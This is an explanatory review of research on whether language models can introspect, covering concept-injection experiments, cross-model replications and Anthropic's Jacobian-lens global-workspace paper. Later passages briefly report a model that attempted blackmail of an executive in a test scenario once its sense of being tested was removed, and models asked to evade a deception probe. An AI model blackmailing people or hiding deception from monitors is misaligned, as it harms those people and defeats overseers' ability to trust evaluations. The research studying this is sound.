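Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a test of introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that nobody should be able to produce the model's answers from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, in which the answer must come from a representation about the model's own representations, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could detect injections reliably without monitoring itself in any deeper sense.

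Some tests fail the first condition. In one, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the vectors for the words in the sentence did as well as the model. When they sorted the sentences along an arbitrary direction in the activations, so that meaning no longer helped, the models scored about as well as they would have by always choosing the more common label.

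Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the text stays the same. The second condition is a problem in Lindsey's trials, because "someone altered my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same occasions. Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which nobody alters the activations but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it.

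Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also often reported an injected thought on gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance, with a bias toward the answer that its activations had been manipulated, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result and failed the three-way version.

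The two-way result is weak evidence against introspection, because someone had tried to put a thought into the model and "yes" was the closest answer available. The three-way result is stronger, but the model can see the instruction to be obsessed, so it could choose the right answer just by reading carefully. A model that fails may have trouble with a complicated task rather than with access to its own states. Singh and colleagues also grant that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Their test shows that in these models, a "yes" isn't a specific sign that someone has altered the activations. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's design cannot establish introspection, and do not conclude that the models lack it.

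Behaviour alone may never show whether a model meets the second condition, because a model following a simple rule and one that truly monitors itself can give the same answers. Singh and colleagues accept this and call for evidence about mechanisms.

### Detection that the answers hide

A model might also notice an injection and deny it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection, so the model could rely only on its stored activations from the earlier text. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" as the next word, which picks up changes too small to see in sampled replies, and averaged it over nine concepts.

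With a plain question, the injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document that explained how information from earlier text can reach later computation and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Sensitivity rose by almost 40 percentage points and false positives by 0.6. The prompt stated in both cases that a concept had been injected, so when the model denied an injection in the uninjected runs, it was contradicting the prompt.

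These figures are evidence against the vectors pushing the model towards "yes" by a constant amount. The rise from 0.2% to 0.3% is a change of about 0.4 in the logit gap, while the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a change of about 4.4, so the same vectors had about ten times as much effect with one prompt as with the other. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so disturbance alone can't explain the result either.

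The factual controls are less decisive. On questions with an obvious answer, the model's chance of saying yes moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But if that chance starts at 0.001%, adding 4.4 to its log-odds would raise it only to about 0.08%. The chance has more room to move on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and there it moved by up to 25.8 points. With several of the prompts, it moved more on these questions than on the question about injection.

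Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of the nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so an increased tendency to write the concept word would not help. They read the answer with the logit lens, which converts activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. With the best prompt, this method identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, it recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The signal was strongest a few layers before the end and then weakened, so the model's final answers showed little of it.

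This is the best evidence against the view that models sense an anomaly but not its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that, like a probe, it shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to have shown second-order monitoring. The concept was easiest to recover with a prompt for which detection was at chance, which fits poorly with the idea of a single introspective ability.

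The effect of the prompt is also hard to interpret. Asking whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" gave a balanced accuracy of 68% without any document, and 84%, the highest of 24 combinations, when the prompt included meaningless filler text. The informative document raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B as well, but lowered it in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. The increase from 0.3% to 39.9% is therefore a real finding about one model and one kind of question, and the same document should not be expected to reveal hidden abilities in other models or with other questions.

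### Tracing the mechanism

Macar and colleagues searched Gemma3-27B for the computation that produces the "yes" answer. Lindsey advised on the study, so it is not fully independent of the original work.

They first tested seven wordings of the prompt. The original, one that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked, and one that told it to be sceptical gave no false positives in either Gemma or Qwen3-235B. The abstract describes this as 0% false positives "across diverse prompts", but two of the seven wordings raised the rate. One hinted at what an injection might feel like, and the other did not mention injections.

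The ability appeared late in training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed a detection on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often on trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did not help, and the ability emerged with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Detections exceeded false alarms by 14.4 percentage points when Macar and colleagues did this training themselves, but by only 0.6 points when they shuffled which answer in each pair was labelled better.

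Macar and colleagues then tested a more specific version of the yes-bias account, in which a vector triggers detection if it lies along one particular direction. Subtracting concept A from concept B and subtracting B from A give opposite vectors, so on this account at most one of them should trigger detection. But for pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed, both triggered detection 23.3% of the time. One direction did account for part of the difference between concepts, so the account is partly right.

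They used transcoders to find the parts of the network involved. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what a layer computes instead of what it contains. They found two kinds of feature. Gate features, in later layers, are active by default and promote the answer "no". Evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances in many different directions. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates.

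Interventions support this account. Resetting the main gate features to the values they take without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from injected runs into normal runs produced claims of an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Intervening on features that directly promote "yes" had almost no such effect. No small group of evidence carriers was essential, which makes that half of the mechanism harder to identify.

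Removing the direction linked to refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal training hides an existing ability. However, the model may have become more likely to answer yes without getting better at detection. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring detection with d′, which is Cohen's d for a detector's responses with and without a signal. The altered model has a d′ of about 1.8. If the original's true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, its d′ was also about 1.8, and the change only made it more likely to answer yes. For comparison, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports a d′ of 5.15 for a model trained to detect steering, which was included to check that the test could register a strong ability.

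The circuit in Gemma meets some of the demand for evidence about mechanisms, but both sides can cite it as support. It is more elaborate than a bias towards answering yes, it responds to a mismatch in the model's own activations, and it controls the report. It also resembles a more complicated version of the rule that Singh and colleagues described, under which the model reports an alteration when activity passes a threshold. Whether such a circuit represents the model's state or merely reacts to it depends partly on what one means by "represent". A useful further experiment would be to suppress the gates while asking other questions that the model usually answers with no, such as whether it has hands. If it then says yes to those too, the gates hold back unlikely claims in general.

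### Which explanations remain, and in which models

| Explanation | Evidence against it | Where it still fits |
|---|---|---|
| An equal push towards "yes" on every question | Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama-3.1-8B, for yes-no questions |
| A push towards "yes" on questions about injected experiences | Qwen3-235B, at some layers | Qwen3-235B, at other layers |
| A single direction that triggers "yes" | Gemma3-27B | Part of the effect in Gemma3-27B |
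| An anomaly signal without content | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in part | Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B |
| A reaction to anything odd, including odd text | The localisation task with concept words in the text | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B |

The table does not include Claude, although the debate began with it. Lindsey's controls make a crude bias toward answering yes less likely in Opus 4.1, but they compared rates of yes answers, which can hide a large shift toward yes. Lindsey also suggested that the mechanism might be a form of anomaly detection, so the last two explanations are compatible with the original paper.

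Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so outsiders cannot run most of the decisive tests. Anthropic's researchers could compare changes in the logit gap on the injection question with changes on factual questions that start from a similar gap. They could ask Claude whether another model has received an injection. They could also stop the injection before Claude replies and check whether it still names the concept. Finally, they could run the three-way version of the gaslight test and look for gates like those in Gemma.

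Two useful tests require no access to activations. Anyone who can use a Claude model can give it the gaslight prompt without an injection and count how often it still reports one. They can also measure false alarms across many wordings of the question. If 3,000 varied control trials produced no false alarms, the upper bound on their rate would fall from 3% to 0.1%, and it would apply to a range of prompts instead of one.

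## Repeating a finding on other models

Some of the groups that repeated the injection experiment on open-weight models found the effect, and others did not. How to interpret a failure depends on whether the group was trying to check the original result or extend it.

### Two kinds of repeat

A direct replication repeats a method as closely as possible on the same kind of system, while a test of cross-model generalisation applies that method to a different system. In psychology the two overlap, because every repeat involves new people. Researchers who study open-weight models can download the same weights an earlier study used and change only the prompts.

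If a large direct replication fails, the original difference was probably due to chance or depended on a detail that nobody reported, like the line-ending character that reversed one of Noël's main results. The original finding may still be true when the same test fails on a different model, because the second model may lack the state or have it in a form that a method tuned on the first model misses.

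| What changes | What stays the same | What a clear failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model's weights | Chance, or dependence on the original prompts |
| Random starting point | Architecture, size and training data | The finding reflects an accident of one training run |
| Size | Developer and most of the training recipe | The state depends on scale, or the method does |
| Family | The experimenter's method | Any of the above, or a difference in data or architecture |

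A success is worth more the further down the table it comes, but a failure gets harder to interpret.

### What could match between two models

A researcher who expects a finding to generalise has to say what should be the same in the next model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possibilities:

- **Function:** both models have a part that does the same job.
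- **Timing:** the part appears at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** it sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relations:** it works with the same kinds of other parts.
- **Configuration:** it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimum and the others as optional, since different systems often do the same job in different ways. The unrelated frames of Oskin's two models, described earlier, are a mismatch in configuration.

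Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, show how position can differ while other things match. They studied how the Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own pattern of drawing on earlier tokens. In Pythia-14M, which has only 24 heads, two heads in layer 3 drew strongly on the word that settles the meaning. Disabling them made the model's activations a worse match for human judgements of how related two uses of a word are. Disabling two other heads in the same layer reduced the match less.

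Rivière and Trott then examined nine more copies of Pythia-14M, trained on the same data from different random starting points. All nine got better at telling the meanings apart at about the same time, and attention to the deciding word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. However, the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who claimed that "layer 3 resolves ambiguity" and then checked only layer 3 of a new copy would have had a roughly even chance of reporting a failed replication.

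They disabled heads only in the standard release, so the evidence about what heads do in the nine copies comes only from attention patterns. The causal result was also weaker in the larger model, Pythia-410M. Some of its heads found the deciding word even in phrases like "friendly kind of lamb", which no head in the smaller model did as reliably across all their tests. Yet disabling the six best candidates had only about a thirtieth of the effect seen in the smaller model, perhaps because the larger model has 384 heads and others can do the same work.

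Trott found the same regular timing and irregular position for a simpler type of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Trott fitted a single curve to nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. It explained 95% of the variation over training in how strongly each model's most specialised head attended to the previous token. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because this kind of attention starts low and ends high in every model, and any two curves that rise once at roughly similar times will agree closely.

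### No successes in 400 injections

Position matters a great deal for one widely discussed null result. An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's injection experiment on Llama-3.1-405B, chosen as the nearest open-weight match for Claude Opus in scale and training. The researcher used two concepts ("love" and text in capital letters), five injection strengths and two wordings of the surrounding prompt, with 20 trials for each combination:

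2 × 5 × 2 × 20 = 400 trials

None of the 400 met a strict standard based on Lindsey's, which required the model to report an injection and name the concept in coherent text. The 80 control trials produced no false alarms. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's own post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) at the scale of its largest models, and is not a general property of large post-trained models.

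The formula used earlier for Lindsey's control trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives these upper bounds on the true rates:

| Trials | n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of concept, strength and wording | 20 | 14% |
| All injections | 400 | 0.7% |
| Controls (false alarms) | 80 | 3.7% |

The bound of 0.7% applies only to the average over all 20 combinations of layer and strength. Claude's 20% was its rate at the best combination, so it should be compared with Llama's rate at single combinations. If Llama had succeeded 20% of the time at one of them, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The null result is therefore good evidence against a rate that high at any given combination tested. A rate of 10% would have produced 20 straight failures about 12% of the time.

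This calculation treats the 20 trials as independent, but they all used the same concept. Claude's 20% was an average over 50 concepts, and detection can vary greatly between concepts, as it did in Gemma. If a model always noticed ten of 50 concepts and never noticed the other 40, two concepts picked at random would both go unnoticed 64% of the time, and more trials with those two would not produce a detection. Neither "love" nor capital letters is among the 50 words that Lederman and Mahowald list as Lindsey's.

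The choice of layer is an even bigger problem. The researcher injected at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through, because that was about where Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and later tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into the same Llama model at eight layers. The model named the concept most often at layer 30 (12.9%), a quarter of the way through, and least often at layer 80 (0.7%). With a true rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also accepted loosely related words as correct, so the rate at layer 80 would probably be even lower under the stricter standard.

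The two studies therefore hardly conflict. The null result suggests that Llama doesn't report injections at the depth where Claude does, but leaves open whether it does so at other depths. The claim that large post-trained models in general have this ability requires only that each model succeed at some combination of layer and strength, so refuting it for Llama would require testing all the plausible combinations. Llama's reports at layer 30 may not amount to introspection, since a push towards "yes" or a signal without content might explain them.

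The researcher acknowledged that the experiment used a small number of concepts, and that rounding the model's weights to 8 bits, to fit it on affordable rented hardware, might have distorted its activations. The researcher also noted that the injection software differed from Anthropic's. The software is unlikely to explain the whole result, because at high strengths Llama reliably named the concept in otherwise nonsensical text, so the vectors were having their usual effect.

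This pattern also reduces the number of informative trials. For capital letters, the output became mostly nonsense at a strength of about 11, and for "love" this happened at a lower strength. Only two of the five strengths, 5 and 10, were below 11, so at most 160 of the 400 trials had much chance of producing a coherent success. No successes in 160 trials gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the success rate. This bound applies only to what the model wrote, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model could carry a clear internal signal of an injection while its written answers denied it.

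### An effect found in every model tested

A different experiment from the same original paper has generalised much better. Lindsey reported that Claude models can alter their own activations when told to "think about" a concept. Lindsey told the models to copy out an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a given word, such as "mirrors", then measured how closely their activations during copying aligned with the vector for that word.

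Another team repeated this on 14 open-weight models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families. Every model represented the word more strongly when instructed to think about it than when instructed not to. Prompts that just mentioned the word, in positive or negative terms, produced a much smaller gap, so the word's presence in the prompt doesn't fully explain the effect.

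The team had to adapt the method for the Gemma family. A few coordinates in Gemma's activations are so large that they dominate any measure of similarity, and the results were very noisy until the team subtracted the average activation. Such changes can give a researcher extra chances to find an effect. This one seems safe because the team computed the average from prompts that contained no instruction to think about anything, so it could not have favoured the right word.

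Some details did not generalise. In recent Claude models, the trace of the word fades before the last layer. The team saw this fading most clearly in the two largest Qwen models and not at all in Tulu. Lindsey had also found larger gaps in less capable Claude models, but the team found no clear trend with size in Qwen or Gemma.

The effect appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and does not clearly grow with size, so the team doubts that metacognition is involved. They suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to. This is plausible but unproven, since the team did not trace the mechanism in any model and a large model could produce the same effect in a different way. The control was also of little practical use in the two models tested for it, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. When told to suppress their signs of deception, they did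 not lower the accuracy of a deception probe beyond noise.

### When models disagree

An average across many models can also fail to describe any of them. *Introspection or entropy?* repeats the injection experiment on 14 open-weight models from five families. Each model's introspection score is its shift towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts minus its shift on factual questions whose answer is no. The average score was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16, which looks like a precise zero.

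The individual scores were nothing like zero. Two were strongly positive (4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.27 for a small Llama) and two strongly negative (−2.79 for an OLMo model and −2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion). If these 14 models stand for open-weight models in general, the interval has to reflect how much models differ. Even if the other ten had identical scores, the standard deviation across models would be

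√(43.9/13) ≈ 1.84

where 43.9 is the sum of squared deviations from the average. The standard error is then 1.84/√14, or 0.49, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.05 to 1.07. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by 2.7, so the data are compatible with a sizeable average effect in either direction. The narrow published interval seems to treat the many injections within each model as independent evidence about models.

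The mismatch test gave a far more uniform result. Each model was asked whether it detected a thought about one concept after an injection of either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models, which came from five families, favoured "yes" significantly more when the concepts matched. This supports the view that models react to a disturbance without recognising its content.

The different results may still be due to the method. In the discussion below *Introspection or entropy?*, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that the vector stayed active while the model answered, whereas their own experiment had removed it beforehand and still recovered the concept. The two studies used different models as well as different procedures, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. Running both procedures on the same models would show whether the procedure affects the result.

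In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller made the broadest attempt so far to resolve such disagreements. Shiller ran existing versions of the injection experiment on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller concluded that the evidence is "fairly messy" and that other factors generally undermine the case for introspection, though definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

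Models may deny having mental states because of how they see themselves as AI systems, which is one of the factors Shiller examined. This could badly distort comparisons between models. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, counted replies that denied any capacity for introspection in the denominator of their detection rates. If two models were equally sensitive to an injection, the one that more often said it had no thoughts would get the lower score.

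Shiller argues that the burden of proof now lies with researchers who have special access to the leading companies' models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection. On this view, if open-weight models produce similar reports for other reasons, such reports are weak evidence of introspection in Claude too. The argument is reasonable if, as Shiller openly assumes, we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection by default. It is not evidence that Claude lacks the ability, though. Lindsey found that trends across Claude models were complex and sensitive to post-training, so results from Llama or Qwen are a poor guide to whether Claude can introspect.

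### Choosing models for a test of generality

A researcher should first decide which models the claim is about. A claim about large models trained as assistants requires a different sample from a claim about transformers trained on text, and a failure in a small base model counts against only the second claim.

The next decision is how to divide the effort between families and sizes. Models in one family usually share training data, a tokeniser and a fine-tuning recipe, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones to imitate the larger. Suppose, as before, that the true d varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a variance of 0.09, and that half of this variance lies between families. Ignoring noise from the prompts, the standard error of the average is:

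| Models tested | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Four sizes of one family | 0.045 + 0.045/4 | 0.24 |
| Two sizes from each of two families | 0.045/2 + 0.045/4 | 0.18 |
| One model from each of four families | 0.045/4 + 0.045/4 | 0.15 |

Under these assumptions, testing four sizes of one family gives as much information about models in general as testing 1.6 independent models would. Even an unlimited number of sizes would only reduce the standard error to 0.21, because testing more sizes doesn't average out effects specific to that family.

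The figure of one half is a guess, and the share will vary with the measure. Two Qwen models differed by almost 7 on the introspection score, so being in the same family didn't make them alike. A disagreement like this is strong evidence against a general claim. Agreement within a family supports the claim less strongly, because anything the models share could be the cause.

Models with different family names can also share base models. Tulu 3 models are Llama 3.1 models with different post-training, so a study that included both would have only one set of base models. Even separate families provide limited assurance. If a finding holds in all five families tested, and they were a random sample, the formula for zero events gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of families where it fails. Real samples aren't random, because the available models reflect the research and commercial interests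 of those who built them, as Trott points out.

If the claim is about scale, it is still worth testing several sizes. With only one model at each size, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between a small and a large model is due to size or to chance differences between training runs. The best design therefore has several seeds at each size, as Pythia does up to 410 million parameters.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions can show where an ability comes from. Macar and colleagues found that preference training gave an OLMo model the ability to detect injections. In the Tulu models, the same type of training reduced the difference between "think" and "don't think" prompts. Both abilities might be called introspective, but preference training affected them in opposite ways, which is a reason to test each separately.

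The seed study and the Llama result both suggest searching for the right layer in each new model instead of copying it from the old one. Researchers should use one set of concepts for the search and another for the final measurement to avoid circular analysis. They should also check that the method works in the new model, for instance by confirming that an injected vector changes what the model writes about. They should report each model's result with an uncertainty interval, alongside the average, so that readers can distinguish a model that lacks the effect from one that was tested too briefly.

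### When one model is enough

Some claims do not need to generalise. Trott considers the objection that interpretability may be idiographic, meaning that it aims to describe individual cases rather than find general laws. Trott replies that the field mostly seeks general mechanisms, but agrees that generality would not matter otherwise.

A finding about a single model can be valuable if many people use that model. Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 5 appears to distinguish tests from real use affects how far to trust its test results, whether or not Qwen does the same. A single case can also refute a general claim. One model that demonstrably monitors its own states would disprove the view that language models can't, even if no other model did so.

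A developer who wants to monitor successive models may need only the method to generalise. Suppose a recipe for fitting a deception probe works on each new model, but the direction, the best layer and the heads involved differ every time. The developer can refit the probe and ignore these differences, provided they have labelled lies to test it on for each new model. Trott responds to a similar argument, about automated tools that would analyse every model afresh, by saying that researchers would still need a theory of generality to understand where the models are alike and where they differ.

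A claim about only one model depends entirely on direct replication, because evidence from other models can neither confirm nor refute it. Anyone with enough hardware can try to replicate a finding on an open-weight model for as long as copies of the weights exist. If the model is closed, outsiders need the developer's permission, and they may lose the chance altogether once the developer stops running it.

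## Anthropic's global workspace claim and its outside replication

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, made the unusually bold claim that a small part of the activations in Claude models works like the workspace in global workspace theory. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the brain's specialised systems, which otherwise work mostly outside awareness. Outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations, but Anthropic showed them a draft before publication and let them test its claims on another model.

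Anthropic published three responses with the paper, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Another is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and reran some of the experiments on an open-weight model.

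Readers could take three claims from the paper, and each needs different evidence:

- Anthropic's new measure, the Jacobian lens, reveals concepts that the model is using.
- Those concepts together act as a workspace.
- This bears on whether the model is conscious.

Outside experiments give good support to the claim about the lens and partial support to the claim about a workspace, but they cannot settle the claim about consciousness.

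### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

1. Take the activation at layer ℓ and token t of some text. Calculate how a tiny change to it would change the last layer's activations at that token and all later ones. The resulting table of rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over tokens and over 1,000 texts, which gives one fixed matrix for each layer, J_ℓ.
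3. Multiply any new activation h by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual last step, a matrix W_U that gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

In symbols, with "norm" for the model's usual rescaling and "softmax" for the conversion of scores into probabilities:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Leaving out J_ℓ gives the older logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers.

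The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a step along direction A raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every text, while a step along direction B raises it by 3 in half the texts and lowers it by 3 in the others. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens connects only A with "spider".

Each token has such a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, can produce when combined with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readouts began to make sense about a third of the way through the network and became predictions of the next word in the last few layers.

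### Testing five properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model can report the contents of the J-space, control them on instruction, reason with them, use them for many purposes, and perform routine tasks without them.

A link with verbal report is almost guaranteed, because the lens is built from effects on the model's output. In the more informative test, the researchers split each concept's vector into its J-space part, which accounts for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the concept it had chosen for another. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

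The reasoning tests used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the answer matching that concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

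A swap could succeed without any reasoning if the vector for the middle step overlaps with the vector for the answer. If the vectors for France and Paris have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of France also adds 4 units in the direction of Paris. If this overlap explained the results, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should work at the same layers. In Sonnet, swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which is good evidence that the model uses the middle step to compute the answer.

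The researchers also built directions for the middle steps without the lens, by subtracting average activations. The J-space part of these directions held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of each direction worked on 28% of the questions, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the swap from altering the J-space further on.

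The evidence that the same vector serves many purposes is weaker. Replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gives. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The trials involved only 16 concepts, so they amount to far fewer than 192 independent tests. Swaps also worked well for countries but poorly for number words.

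To test routine tasks, the researchers gave Sonnet eight passages in various languages and replaced the vector for each passage's language with another language's vector. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. With only eight passages, even eight successes are compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

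A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, and measured performance on 14 tasks. Multi-step reasoning scores fell to almost zero at the strongest setting, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic's plain-language summary lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't need the J-space. Most of the tasks with little loss involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while most of those with larger losses require the model to compose an answer, so answer format may explain part of the pattern. It can't easily explain all of it, because the model still predicted most ordinary text normally.

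Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space. Predicting in advance which tasks need it would be a better test, but they acknowledge that they can't yet do this for arbitrary tasks.

### What Nanda reproduced on Qwen

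With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts. Anthropic's own checks had suggested that ten texts work almost as well as 1,000. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
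| Layers fall into distinct blocks | Similar, but less clean |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Text with typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Questions with an unstated middle step | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda's list does not include removing the J-space, comparing flexible with routine tasks, or using one vector for many purposes. These are the experiments that would distinguish a workspace from a simple store of intermediate results.

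Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, by which he mainly means that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it. The results for languages and typos support this. The word-association result is weaker evidence because Nanda judged it a success after inspecting examples, arguing that the new dataset accepted only one answer per question.

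The questions with a middle step are a more serious problem. Comparing swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer ruled out the simpler explanation in Claude but not in Qwen, perhaps because the questions put to Qwen were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Rhyme planning and arithmetic, which were among the Claude results Nanda found most convincing, both failed to replicate in Qwen. He suggests that experimenter error or a less capable model may be the reason. The model, datasets and number of texts all differed from Anthropic's, so these failures are only weak evidence about Claude. But the evidence for reasoning through the J-space still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

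Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour, but he also expects many false positives and does not expect it to flag everything important. He was impressed by a case in which Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it, an explanation he would not have thought of.

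Nanda was less convinced by an experiment on evaluation awareness. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. Nanda objects that the removal may only keep the model from writing such words, and that reasoning which never mentions a test will naturally lead to different actions. He would also like data on how often the lens gives false positives, which is needed to set a sensible alarm threshold.

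### Invited review and later tests

Anthropic's invitations let Nanda see a draft and prepare a replication early, and questions from Dehaene and Naccache led to new experiments. All three commentaries raise substantial doubts. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and no independent editor could require changes or reject the paper. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the result, since it supports their theory. Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with a first draft. Authors don't choose journal referees or groups that repeat a study on their own initiative, so agreement from them is less likely to result from how they were selected.

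Several groups have since used the lens on their own initiative. They are not a random sample, because people who adopt a tool usually expect it to work, and failed attempts may go unpublished. The reproduction that needed the least compute, *JLence*, ran on one laptop with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *JLence* reimplemented the method from its description and checked that the Jacobians matched direct measurements to within about 1–2%. This check confirms that the Jacobians were calculated correctly, but it does not confirm the interpretation of the results. The website Neuronpedia hosts lenses for open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, each with a variant that changes how the Jacobian is computed.

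*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is the most extensive replication. Wang and Reid fitted lenses on 1,000 texts and ran eleven families of intervention experiments, including some missing from Nanda's list, such as ablation and flexible use. Their standard model was again Qwen 3.6 27B, which they wrongly say belongs to the family Anthropic studied. The other two, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Wang and Reid report workspace-like behaviour in both looped models, but with important differences. Huginn named concepts it had computed itself 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept the researchers had injected.

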